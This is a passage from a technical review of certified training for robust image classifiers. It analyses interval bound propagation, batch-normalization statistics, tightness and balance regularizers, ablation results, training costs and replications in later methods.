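- Some code uses running averages for the attack and the certified loss but current batch statistics for the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues use the current clean batch for all of them. They report that the inconsistency had prevented training on a mixture of the two losses.

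The inconsistent statistics probably matter little for plain IBP, which uses no attack. Its best settings in the benchmark also gave the ordinary loss zero weight for all five combinations of dataset and radius. Several newer methods benefited from including the ordinary loss, with a weight of up to 0.3.

For testing, Mao and colleagues replace batch normalization's running averages with population statistics, which they compute over the training data once the weights are final. Running averages can fail to match the finished network because they include values from earlier weights. Computing the population statistics takes only ordinary forward passes, so it adds little to the training time.

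No experiment in this work varies the batch normalization statistics alone. In the closest one, Mao and colleagues trained plain IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, using published settings in their corrected code. Certified accuracy was 93.18%, compared with the published 93.10%. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and they also used a stronger verifier. Tuning the other settings then raised the result to 93.80%. They argue that the effects of normalization and tuning cannot be fully separated, because correct normalization makes additional settings usable.

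A second comparison used CNN5, a smaller five-layer network, and the code behind *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. The differences are much larger:

| Method | Certified accuracy, Mao and colleagues' code | Certified accuracy, earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88% | 81.81% |
| SABR | 92.62% | 90.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49% | 91.45% |

SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked image. Mao and colleagues present these results as evidence for their implementation, but according to the table's labels, the training settings changed along with the code. Plain IBP also lost five points of clean accuracy in the earlier code, which suggests that the configuration was poorly suited. Normalization alone probably doesn't explain the 11-point gap, especially since the errors Mao and colleagues describe mainly concern methods that use attacks.

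Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in a third code base and judged the differences negligible. For Shi and colleagues' recipe on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they obtained a certified accuracy of 33.63%, compared with 34.97% for the published best run and 34.42% for the mean of five runs. The 0.8-point gap from the mean is larger than the variation between Shi and colleagues' runs, but any part of the code could have caused it. The gap suggests that if normalization statistics change accuracy by less than about one point, the effect would be hard to detect by comparing code bases.

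Outside certified training, the choice of batch normalization statistics can have a large effect. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports an MNIST network that classified 7% of attacked images correctly when it used statistics estimated from clean images during training, and 69% when it used statistics from the test batch. The attack had shifted the values inside the network away from the clean averages. Certified networks cannot simply use test-batch statistics, because the prediction for one image would then depend on the other images in its batch, and the usual certificate covers changes to only one image.

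## Controlled tests of the regularizers and of each part of the recipe

Shi and colleagues combine a new initialization, full batch normalization and two regularizers, which are loss terms applied only until the perturbation radius reaches its final value. One regularizer penalizes wide intervals, and the other penalizes an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. In their tests on CIFAR-10, batch normalization gave the largest gain and the regularizers gave a smaller one. The initialization helped only when used with the regularizers.

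Shi and colleagues call these terms warm-up regularizers, but the terms do nearly all their work during the ramp-up.

### The tightness regularizer

For every hidden layer, this term compares the mean width of the intervals entering the ReLU with the mean width of the input box. In a network with m hidden layers,

tightness loss = (1/m) × Σ max(0, τ − input width / layer width) / τ.

Shi and colleagues fix the tolerance τ (tau), which lies between 0 and 1, at 0.5. A layer adds to the loss only when its mean width exceeds 1/τ times the input width, or twice the input width at τ = 0.5. Setting τ to 1 would penalize any widening. They chose a looser limit to leave the network some capacity.

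In the small example network, the input intervals are 0.2 wide at radius 0.1 and both hidden intervals are 0.4 wide. The ratio of input width to hidden width is 0.5, so the penalty is zero. If the hidden weights were twice as large, the hidden intervals would be 0.8 wide and the penalty would be (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. The penalty would be 0.9 with weights ten times as large and 0.99 with weights a hundred times as large.

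The penalty levels off at 1, so it has almost no gradient where the intervals are widest. The table below gives values for an untrained CNN-7 without batch normalization, calculated from PyTorch's default weights and the difference gains given earlier. The last column shows the effect of narrowing one layer while leaving the others unchanged.

| Hidden layer | Layer width / input width | Penalty | Fall in penalty if the layer narrows by 10% |
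|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 94 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 790 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 6,700 | 1.00 | 0.00003 |
| 6 | 300,000 | 1.00 | below 0.000001 |

The average penalty is 0.85, but the term acts almost entirely on the first two layers. It is therefore better at keeping narrow intervals narrow than at shrinking intervals that have already exploded.

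IBP initialization gives the penalty a much better starting point. Without batch normalization, the bounds at every hidden layer then start twice as wide as the input bounds. At τ = 0.5, the penalty begins at exactly this width, where any further widening increases it at the steepest rate.

Batch normalization spoils this match because it widens the intervals again. It also lets training reduce the tightness loss while the certified loss stays practically the same. For example, if training halves the learned scale and shift of one batch normalization layer, the intervals entering the ReLU become half as wide, but the clean values shrink equally, and the next normalization layer restores both.

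The formula is undefined at a radius of zero, where every width is zero. Shi and colleagues' timings suggest that their code still computes intervals in the warm-up epoch, presumably at a tiny positive radius. On CIFAR-10, that epoch takes 64 seconds with the regularizers, as long as a ramp-up epoch, but only 30 seconds with plain IBP.

### The balance regularizer

The second term looks at the centres of the intervals entering a layer's ReLUs. It does not count active and inactive neurons. Instead, it compares how much each group contributes to the mean and the variance of the layer's centres:

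- mean ratio = (sum of the active neurons' centres) / (sum of the inactive neurons' centres, with the sign reversed)
- variance ratio = (sum of squared distances from the layer's mean, over active neurons) / (the same sum over inactive neurons).

Unstable neurons enter the layer's mean but neither of the two groups. For each ratio r, the smaller of r and 1/r measures the balance, with 1 as a perfect score. The layer's penalty is

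[max(0, τ − balance of means) + max(0, τ − balance of variances)] / τ,

and the balance loss is its average over the hidden layers. At τ = 0.5, each ratio can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 2 without a penalty.

The next table shows this calculation for three layers of four neurons each. Every interval has a radius of 0.1, so all neurons with positive centres are active and all those with negative centres are inactive.

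| Centres | Mean ratio | Variance ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, −0.4, −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 | 0.17 | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| 1.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 | 1.00 | 2.88 | 0.31 |

The last row shows why the term needs both ratios. A single strongly active neuron can balance three inactive ones in the mean, but it then lies so far from the layer's mean that it dominates the variance. If all active neurons share one centre, all inactive neurons share another and none are unstable, the variance ratio equals the number of inactive neurons divided by the number of active ones. To stay within the tolerance in this case, neither group can be more than twice as large as the other.

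A neuron's state changes abruptly when a bound crosses zero, so the counts have no useful gradient and the balance loss can only move the centres. In the layer with centres 0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, a small gradient step raises the centres at 0.2 and −0.3, which brings the neuron at −0.3 closer to becoming unstable. Unlike the tightness loss, the balance loss does not change when training rescales a whole layer, because both ratios stay the same.

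Shi and colleagues apply the balance term only when there is at least one active and one inactive neuron, since the ratios are otherwise undefined or zero. Nearly all neurons are unstable at the very start of training, so the term may not apply then. It also stops applying if a layer becomes entirely inactive. The tightness term does not help in that case either, because it does not penalize narrow intervals. Together the regularizers can discourage training from moving towards a constant network, but they do not penalize a network that is already constant.

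Xiao and colleagues (2019) had earlier used a regularizer for a different purpose, reducing the number of unstable neurons during adversarial training so that an exact solver could verify the network faster. Shi and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' finding that this regularizer did not improve certified training. Making all the unstable neurons inactive can satisfy such a penalty, and IBP training already tends to do that.

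### How the terms enter the loss

Both regularizers share one weight, λ (lambda):

- total loss = certified loss + λ × (tightness loss + balance loss)
- λ = λ₀ × (1 − ε/ε_target).

Here ε is the current training radius and ε_target is the final one. Shi and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a target radius of 8/255, λ is 0.25 when the radius reaches 4/255 and zero at the full radius, where the network trains on the certified loss alone.

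λ stays high for much of the ramp-up because the radius rises slowly at first. On the fourth-power curve used earlier to approximate their schedule, λ would be 0.46 after 20 of the 80 ramp-up epochs, 0.31 after 40 and 0.15 after 60.

The tightness loss cannot exceed 1 and the balance loss cannot exceed 2, so at λ₀ = 0.5 the regularizers add at most 1.5 to the total loss. That is enough to matter when the certified loss is near 2.30, the value for a constant network on ten classes, but it would be negligible if the certified loss were in the thousands.

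The tightness term has an advantage early in the ramp-up. At a tiny radius, the certified loss is almost the ordinary loss and hardly depends on the interval widths, but the ratio of input width to layer width is nearly the same at any tiny radius. The regularizer can therefore tighten the bounds before the certified loss has much effect on them. As the radius grows, the regularizer's effect fades and the certified loss does more of the tightening.

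### The ablation

An ablation adds or removes parts of a method while keeping the rest fixed. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with five runs for each configuration. These are the mean certified accuracies on the 160-epoch schedule:

| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Both regularizers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 30.57% |
| Convolutions only | No | No | 30.79% |
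| Every hidden layer | No | No | 32.99% |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | No | 32.37% |
| Every hidden layer | No | Yes | 33.66% |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Yes | 34.42% |

Certified accuracy rises by 3.85 points from the first row to the last. Batch normalization accounts for 2.42 of those points (63%), and nearly all of that gain comes from normalizing the hidden fully connected layer as well as the convolutions. This layer holds about 16.8 million of the network's 17 million weights and has by far the largest fan-in, which may be why normalizing it matters so much.

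The initialization and the regularizers together add the remaining 1.43 points. The standard deviations are 0.29 points for batch normalization alone and 0.32 for the full recipe. With five runs each, a difference of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy also rises, from 46.20% to 48.28%.

The effect of IBP initialization on certified accuracy depends on whether the regularizers are used. It lowers accuracy by 0.62 points without them and raises it by 0.76 points with them. The regularizers add 0.67 points with default weights and 2.05 with IBP initialization. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding them, the regularizers contribute 1.36 points and the initialization only 0.07. But the two work far better together than their separate effects would predict, which is the main result and is lost in the averages. The full recipe reaches 34.42%, compared with 33.04%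 if the effects simply added up.

The shape of the tightness penalty may explain this interaction better than the weak early signal that Shi and colleagues blame, because batch normalization restores the clean signal. Narrower starting intervals put more layers in the range where the penalty has a useful gradient. But the evidence is incomplete. Even with IBP initialization, intervals in the last layer of the batch-normalized CNN-7 were still about 100,000 times as wide as the input in the first epoch. That is far into the flat part of the penalty, so only the earlier layers could have benefited at that stage.

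Each of the six configurations uses both regularizers or neither. Any gain could come entirely from the tightness term, so the ablation cannot show whether better balance between neuron states improves accuracy. Two more configurations, each with a single regularizer, would have tested this directly.

The full recipe helped about as much on the 70-epoch schedule as on the 160-epoch one, although Shi and colleagues designed it to make short schedules work. At 70 epochs, it certified about 31.2% of the test images, compared with 30.12% for batch normalization alone, a gain of 1.1 points. The gain at 160 epochs was 1.4 points. Even with the full recipe, the shorter schedule certified fewer images than the longer one.

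### The recipe without batch normalization

In the test that switched centring and scaling on and off, all four networks apparently used the initialization and the regularizers. Together they add 1.43 points with full batch normalization, but without it they brought no gain over plain IBP. The weak clean signal is a more convincing explanation here than in the main ablation, because the unnormalized network has nothing to restore the differences between images that IBP initialization shrinks.

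The neuron counts also cast doubt on the balance term. If the inference about the settings is correct, the unnormalized network was trained with that term and still ended with 12 inactive neurons for every active one. Even with full batch normalization, the ratio was 3.6 to 1. Both ratios are well outside the two-to-one range that the simplest case of the variance ratio would allow at τ = 0.5. Because λ is zero for the final 79 epochs, the term may have kept the groups closer earlier, when its weight was high. But it did not produce a lasting balance, and without batch normalization it evidently did little to counter the tendency toward inactive neurons.

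### Larger starting weights

The ablation and the Kaiming result together cover three weight scales, all tested with full batch normalization and no regularizers. The gains below are for a fan-in of 1,152, and the range for Kaiming includes its normal and uniform versions.

| Initialization | Difference gain | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 19 to 21 | 31.93% |
| PyTorch default | 8.5 | 32.99% |
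| IBP initialization | 1 | 32.37% |

The drop from the default to Kaiming weights is more than three times the standard deviation of either set of runs, so it is probably real. The middle scale worked best of the three. If a smaller difference gain were what improved training, as Shi and colleagues argue, IBP initialization should have worked best. In this network, the difference gain alone does not predict which initialization gives the highest certified accuracy.

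### Sensitivity to the regularizers' weight

Shi and colleagues varied λ₀ over a factor of twenty, again with five runs of 160 epochs for each value. The row for λ₀ = 0 comes from the ablation, since a weight of zero removes both regularizers but keeps the initialization and full batch normalization.

| λ₀ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Standard deviation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given here | 32.37% | not given here |
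| 0.1 | 46.97% | 33.56% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 46.92% | 33.46% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 48.28% | 34.42% | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 49.02% | 34.58% | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 46.20% | 33.09% | 0.26 |

The smallest weight, 0.1, gives more than half the improvement that 0.5 gives. Weights of 0.5 and 1.0 give nearly equal certified accuracy, although 1.0 gives somewhat higher clean accuracy. At 2.0 both measures fall sharply, perhaps because too much of the ramp-up goes toward satisfying the regularizers instead of learning to classify.

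Every tested value of λ₀ improves on the initialization alone, and in that sense Shi and colleagues are right to conclude that their method is not very sensitive to λ₀. However, the results range from 33.09% to 34.58%, a spread of 1.5 points, which is as large as the full recipe's advantage over plain IBP with batch normalization. Setting λ₀ to 2.0 gives 33.09%, about the same as the 32.99% that batch normalization gives without regularizers.

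They used λ₀ = 0.5 for all their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 results without tuning it for each case. It was not the best value in this test, so careful selection of λ₀ does not explain the reported gain. On TinyImageNet they used 0.1, which they relate to the smaller final radius of 1/255. They kept the tolerance τ at 0.5 everywhere.

### The mean and the best run

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10, the best of five runs, rather than the mean of 34.42%. The other four runs averaged 34.28%.

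The best of several runs overstates what one run is likely to achieve. The highest of five results drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best run added 0.55 points here, but with a standard deviation of 0.32 points, it would add nearly 0.4 points on average even if all the runs used identical settings.

This matters because the differences between methods are small. The recipe's mean is 1.43 points better than the mean for plain IBP with full batch normalization, and its best run, the headline figure, is 1.98 points better than that same mean. Against the 33.38% that Xu and colleagues reached with a 2,000-epoch run, the advantage is 1.04 points for the mean and 1.59 for the best run. The recipe leads in both cases, but using the headline figure makes its lead roughly 40 to 50% larger.

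### Training cost

The regularizers need little computation, since IBP already produces the intervals they use. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues measured 64.0 seconds per epoch with the regularizers during the ramp-up, compared with 54.8 for plain IBP. At full radius the times are the same. The next table gives their timings in hours on one graphics card, with the hours for the 70-epoch runs calculated from the times per epoch.

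| Method | Epochs | Hours | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, full batch normalization | 70 | 1.1 | 30.12% |
| Full recipe | 70 | 1.1 | about 31.2% |
| Plain IBP, full batch normalization | 160 | 2.4 | 32.99% |
| Full recipe | 160 | 2.6 | 34.42% |
| Xu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 33.38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 101 | 33.06% |

The full recipe is about 22 times faster than the method of Xu and colleagues and about 38 times faster than that of Zhang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report a speedup of 20 to 60 times, a range that also covers the comparison with a concurrent method by Lyu and colleagues. The recipe uses 12.5 times fewer epochs than the 2,000-epoch run, and each epoch is about 1.8 times faster on average.

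Most of this saving does not depend on the new initialization or the regularizers. Plain IBP with full batch normalization and a 160-epoch schedule reached 32.99% in 2.4 hours, within 0.4 points of both long CROWN-IBP runs. The earlier networks and training settings differed in several other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of batch normalization.

Those two parts still take little training time for the accuracy they add. On the 70-epoch schedule, they add about 1.1 points of certified accuracy and less than four minutes of training. Extending plain IBP from 70 to 160 epochs adds 2.9 points but takes another 82 minutes. Across three networks and three datasets, the full recipe lengthened training by 3% to 13% compared with plain IBP on the same schedule.

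## Tests on other networks, datasets and training methods

Shi and colleagues' recipe improved plain IBP on every network, dataset and perturbation radius they tried, in most cases raising certified accuracy by 0.4 to 2 percentage points. With CROWN-IBP, batch normalization still helped, but the initialization and the regularizers made little difference. Later methods use the whole recipe, usually without separate tests of its parts.

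### Other architectures and datasets

Besides CNN-7, Shi and colleagues trained two networks with residual connections, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt. The Wide-ResNet has three blocks with many channels per layer. They removed its average pooling layer because the layer worsened the results of every training method they compared. The ResNeXt splits the convolutions in each block into two parallel groups.

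The table gives certified accuracy with the 160-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10 and the 20-epoch ramp-up for the other two datasets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are means of five runs for CNN-7 and three runs for the other networks.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Plain IBP | Full recipe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CNN-7 | 87.97% | 88.97% | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Wide-ResNet | 87.07% | 88.24% | 1.17 |
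| MNIST, 0.4 | ResNeXt | 84.64% | 86.57% | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 32.99% | 34.42% | 1.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 32.55% | 34.09% | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt | 31.72% | 33.09% | 1.37 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 17.16% | 17.64% | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide-ResNet | 16.83% | 17.25% | 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ResNeXt | 12.90% | 14.22% | 1.32 |

All these networks, including the plain IBP ones, have batch normalization after every hidden layer, so the gains come only from the initialization and the regularizers. Batch normalization was the part of the recipe that helped most on CNN-7. Shi and colleagues do not report Wide-ResNet or ResNeXt results without it, so its effect on those two architectures under plain IBP remains untested.

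For CNN-7 and Wide-ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gains are several times the standard deviation between runs. The ResNeXt results are less certain. On CIFAR-10 with the 70-epoch schedule, ResNeXt gained only 0.57 points, and its three runs with the recipe had a standard deviation of 0.59. On MNIST, the standard deviation for ResNeXt fell from 0.94 points with plain IBP to 0.17 with the recipe. This suggests steadier training, although three runs give only a rough estimate of variation.

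The TinyImageNet figures have no standard deviations. A gain of 0.48 points is 48 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance in a single comparison. But the recipe also did better with the 10-epoch ramp-up on all three networks, by 0.47, 0.51 and 1.38 points, and chance is a less likely explanation for gains in all six comparisons.

Shi and colleagues argue that IBP initialization helps more in deep networks, where the bounds explode more severely. In support, they plot the certified error on the training images for ResNeXt on TinyImageNet, which is lower with the initialization, especially in the early epochs. They do not give a final test result for the initialization alone. Depth might explain why ResNeXt, which has six blocks on TinyImageNet, gained more than CNN-7 on that dataset. It does not explain why the three-block version used on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gained more than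 CNN-7 only on MNIST.

The full recipe helped ResNeXt more than CNN-7 on the two datasets where ResNeXt had trained badly with plain IBP, as one would expect if the recipe stabilizes training. With plain IBP, ResNeXt was 3.3 points behind CNN-7 on MNIST and 4.3 behind on TinyImageNet, but only 1.3 behind on CIFAR-10. With the full recipe, it was still 2.4 points behind on MNIST and 3.4 behind on TinyImageNet.

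The TinyImageNet result also beat the previous record by 1.78 percentage points. Xu and colleagues had set that record in 2020, certifying 15.86% of the images after 800 epochs of training, ten times as many as Shi and colleagues used. But plain IBP on the batch-normalized CNN-7 already reached 17.16%, so the initialization and the regularizers account for only about a quarter of the improvement. The rest could come from several other changes, such as using the full 64-by-64-pixel images, which Xu and colleagues had cropped to 56 by 56.

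### Other perturbation radii

Shi and colleagues tested four more radii on CNN-7, again with full batch normalization in both networks:

| Dataset | Training radius | Test radius | Plain IBP | Full recipe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.1 | 97.83% | 97.95% | 0.12 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.3 | 92.39% | 93.10% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 51.25% | 52.85% | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 23.64% | 24.48% | 0.84 |

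These results also lack standard deviations. The gain on MNIST at radius 0.1 is only 12 images, and clean accuracy fell by 0.04 points, so the recipe has no clear effect at that radius. The test at 0.3 adds less evidence than it seems to, because it uses the same training radius, 0.4, as the main MNIST experiment.

On CIFAR-10, the recipe's gain shrinks as the radius grows, from 1.60 points at 2/255 to 1.43 at 8/255 and 0.84 at 16/255. If the recipe helped mainly by preventing huge bounds at the full radius, the gain should grow instead, because interval widths in an untrained network are proportional to the radius. But accuracy is also much lower at 16/255, and the three gains are similar as a share of plain IBP's accuracy, at 3% to 4%.

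At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the choice of bounds matters more than the recipe. Shi and colleagues also trained a version of CROWN-IBP that uses linear bounds throughout training instead of switching to interval bounds. It certified 56.39% of the images, 3.5 percentage points more than IBP with the full recipe. The same version with loss fusion certified only 39.56%.

### Transfer to CROWN-IBP

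With loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly, CROWN-IBP needs one backward pass instead of one for each class. Shi and colleagues added batch normalization to CROWN-IBP with and without this shortcut, using CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the 160-epoch schedule:

| CROWN-IBP version | Before | With full batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Without loss fusion | 31.98% | 33.07% |
| With loss fusion | 23.89% | 31.2% |

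The last figure is higher than their main result for the same method and schedule, which was a mean of 30.33% over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.38. They do not explain the difference. It is far too small to account for the gain of about seven points, but repeated runs would make the gain of 1.1 points without loss fusion more convincing.

Adding IBP initialization or the regularizers on top of batch normalization did not change the results significantly, according to Shi and colleagues, who give no figures for these runs. They suggest two reasons:

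- CROWN-IBP already has tighter bounds, so there is less for the initialization and the tightness regularizer to improve.
- CROWN-IBP has a weaker bias toward inactive neurons, so there is less for the balance regularizer to correct.

For plain IBP, each regularizer helps on its own. The ablation on CNN-7 includes two configurations with a single regularizer, in addition to the six in the earlier table. With full batch normalization and IBP initialization, certified accuracy on the 160-epoch schedule was 32.37% without regularizers, 33.26% with the tightness term, 33.54% with the balance term and 34.42% with both. The balance term alone added 1.2 points, more than twice the standard deviation of either set of runs. On the 70-epoch schedule it added only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs, while the tightness term added 0.6.

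Shi and colleagues test their explanation for CROWN-IBP only by measuring its share of active neurons, which is 19%. That is higher than in their improved IBP network in some settings but not in every setting, since the full IBP recipe left 21.3% active in the 160-epoch test of centring and scaling. The measurement gives some support to the second reason, but the first is untested because they report no interval widths for CROWN-IBP.

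The training schedule may be another reason, which they do not discuss. The weights of the linear bounds and of the regularizers both fall to zero as the radius rises. The regularizers are therefore strongest when CROWN-IBP's loss depends least on the interval bounds, and have no weight once the loss depends entirely on those bounds. Keeping the regularizers' weight constant until the end of the ramp-up would show whether this matters.

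### Retraining in the CTRAIN library

Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in CTRAIN, their own library for certified training, to check that their results did not depend on the code. For Shi and colleagues' recipe, they used CNN-7 on CIFAR-10:

| | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Published certified accuracy, interval bounds | 52.85% | 34.97% (best run), 34.42% (mean) |
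| CTRAIN certified accuracy, CROWN | 53.21% | 33.63% |
| CTRAIN accuracy under attack | 57.50% | 36.93% |

At 2/255, the retrained network matched the published result. At 8/255, it was 0.8 points below the published mean. Kaulen and colleagues call this difference negligible, but it exceeds the 0.5-point threshold for significance that they use elsewhere in the paper. They chose that threshold because 0.5 points was the largest standard deviation they found when they trained each method with three random seeds.

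The shortfall is not specific to this recipe. At 8/255, all four methods retrained in CTRAIN scored 0.3 to 2.3 points below their published results, though some of those comparisons also involve different verifiers, schedules or networks.

Even the comparison for plain IBP is inexact because the verifier changed. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but Zhang and colleagues found that it certified far fewer images than interval bounds on a network trained with IBP. If Kaulen and colleagues used CROWN alone, the 33.63% could be lower than what interval bounds would certify. If they ran IBP first and CROWN only on the remaining images, as in their hyperparameter search, adding CROWN could only raise the figure. The accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, so at 8/255 the true value lies between 33.63% and 36.93%, a range that includes the original mean of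 34.42%.

This replication approximately confirms the accuracy that the recipe reaches, but not the gain over plain IBP, because Kaulen and colleagues did not retrain the network without the recipe's parts. The gain would be worth replicating too, since the shortfall of 0.8 points is more than half of the 1.43 points that the initialization and the regularizers added in the original experiment.

### A different activation function

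Lyu and colleagues (2021) changed the activation function instead of the starting weights or the loss, replacing the ReLU with a parameterized ramp. In its simplest form, the ramp is zero for negative inputs, equals its input up to a limit r that training adjusts, and stays at r for larger inputs.

The upper limit lets a neuron output an interval of zero width when it is active as well as when it is inactive. With r = 0.4, a ramp maps the input interval from 0.5 to 0.9 to the single value 0.4, while a ReLU would leave the interval unchanged. The neuron can therefore indicate that a feature is present without widening the intervals in later layers. This addresses the same bias toward inactive neurons as the balance regularizer.

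Shi and colleagues list the results of Lyu and colleagues beside their own and estimate the training times for CIFAR-10. The table gives these times in hours on one graphics card:

| Method | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Epochs on CIFAR-10 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with the ramp | 89.12% | 32.91% | 3,200 | 49 |
| CROWN-IBP with the ramp | 89.39% | 34.92% | 3,200 | 153 |
| Full recipe, mean | 88.97% | 34.42% | 160 | 2.6 |
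| Full recipe, best run | 89.18% | 34.97% | 160 | 2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP with the ramp reached a certified accuracy 1.9 points higher than the CROWN-IBP network that Zhang and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs. Part of that gain may come from verification, because Lyu and colleagues certified their networks with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. Training with the ramp reaches about the same accuracy as Shi and colleagues' recipe but takes 19 to 58 times as long on CIFAR-10. Most of that difference comes from the long schedule, since Lyu and colleagues estimated that the ramp itself adds only 9% to the training time of IBP and 51% to that of CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues did not try the ramp on a short schedule or combine it with their recipe.

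### Adoption by later methods

The recipe became a standard starting point for methods that mix interval bounds with attacks. Kaulen and colleagues report that all recent work, including SABR and MTL-IBP, uses the initialization, and that all state-of-the-art methods use the regularizers. The usual test network, they add, is the CNN-7 with batch normalization before every ReLU. They say the initialization generally helps, but in the original ablation on the 160-epoch schedule, it helped only when combined with the regularizers.

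A method from 2026 shows how this inheritance works. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network, the student, on the loss

(1 − α) × (distillation loss) + α × (certified loss).

The distillation loss compares the student's class probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's probabilities on the original image. The certified loss is the ordinary IBP loss, and α sets its weight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's certified accuracy, measured with a complete verifier, averaged 35.78% over three runs.

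Melis and colleagues built their method on the benchmark library of Mao and colleagues. The student starts from IBP initialization, has batch normalization after every layer except the last, and trains for one epoch at radius zero before a smooth ramp-up with both regularizers. The teacher starts from Kaiming weights, since its training does not use interval bounds. The schedules are longer than the original ones in two of the four settings compared here:

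| Setting | Ramp-up and total epochs, Shi and colleagues | Ramp-up and total epochs, Melis and colleagues | Starting weight of the regularizers, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 70 | 20 of 70 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 of 160 | 80 of 160 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80 of 160 | 120 of 240 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 of 80 | 80 of 160 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

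Melis and colleagues vary the teacher, the form of the distillation loss, the value of α and the random seed, but they do not remove or change the initialization, batch normalization or regularizers. They use the same training settings when comparing their method with other distillation methods, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how these components affect the results.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy by 0.5 points, and showing the teacher the attacked image lowered it by 0.8. The inherited initialization and regularizers could matter as much as these tested choices, since together they had added 1.43 points to plain IBP at the same radius.

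The original ablation may not carry over to such a method, because the balance between the loss terms is very different. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues set α to 0.01 and start the regularizers at a weight of 0.5. The original recipe starts the regularizers at the same weight but gives the certified loss a weight of 1. Relative to the certified loss, the regularizers are therefore about a hundred times as strong at the start of the ramp-up as in the original recipe. They may do most of the early tightening or restrict the student unnecessarily, and only a run without them could show which. Kaulen and colleagues varied the regularizers' weight for SABR and MTL-IBP in their automated search, but they kept the initialization and batch normalization fixed.

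## Older methods retrained with tuned settings

IBP's published certified accuracy is a weak baseline for judging newer methods, partly because it was measured with a weaker verifier. Mao and colleagues retrained IBP, CROWN-IBP and four newer methods in one code base and certified every network the same way. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99%, and more than half of that gain came from the verifier. At 8/255, the newer methods' lead in certified accuracy became too small to distinguish from chance.

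In these comparisons, "IBP" means Shi and colleagues' full recipe, with the initialization and both regularizers, not the plain version from the ablations.

### Why published results were hard to compare

Complete verification takes much longer than IBP training. On Mao and colleagues' hardware, an IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 3 hours to train and 36 to certify. STAPS, a newer method that combines SABR with TAPS, took about 13 hours to train and 83 to certify. To save time, researchers often copied the results of older methods from earlier papers.

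For example, the main table of *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, compares results obtained with different verifiers. At 2/255, it lists a certified accuracy of 62.84% for SABR, measured with a complete verifier called MN-BaB, and 52.85% for IBP, which Shi and colleagues had measured with interval bounds. According to the caption, the older results come from the literature, but the ten-point difference still combines the effects of the training method and the verifier.

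### Fixed and searched settings

Mao and colleagues used the same basic setup for every certified method:

- The network is CNN-7 with batch normalization after every layer except the last. On TinyImageNet, they doubled the stride of the last convolution to save computation.
- Training starts from IBP initialization. The regularizers start at a weight of 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet.
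- Batch normalization follows the corrected procedure described earlier.
- The optimizer, its initial learning rate and the size of the two later reductions are the same as in Shi and colleagues' recipe.
- Verification starts with interval bounds, then tries CROWN-IBP bounds on the images that remain uncertified. MN-BaB gets up to 1,000 seconds for each image that neither can certify.

The ramp-up and total training lengths match those listed earlier for Melis and colleagues, who built on this code. Training therefore lasts longer than in Shi and colleagues' recipe on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (240 epochs instead of 160) and on TinyImageNet (160 instead of 80). Training starts with one epoch of warm-up, except on MNIST.

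The search covered a different group of settings:

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Weight of the L1 penalty | Six values from 0.000001 to 0.00005, plus 0.000003 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
| κ, the weight of the ordinary loss | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
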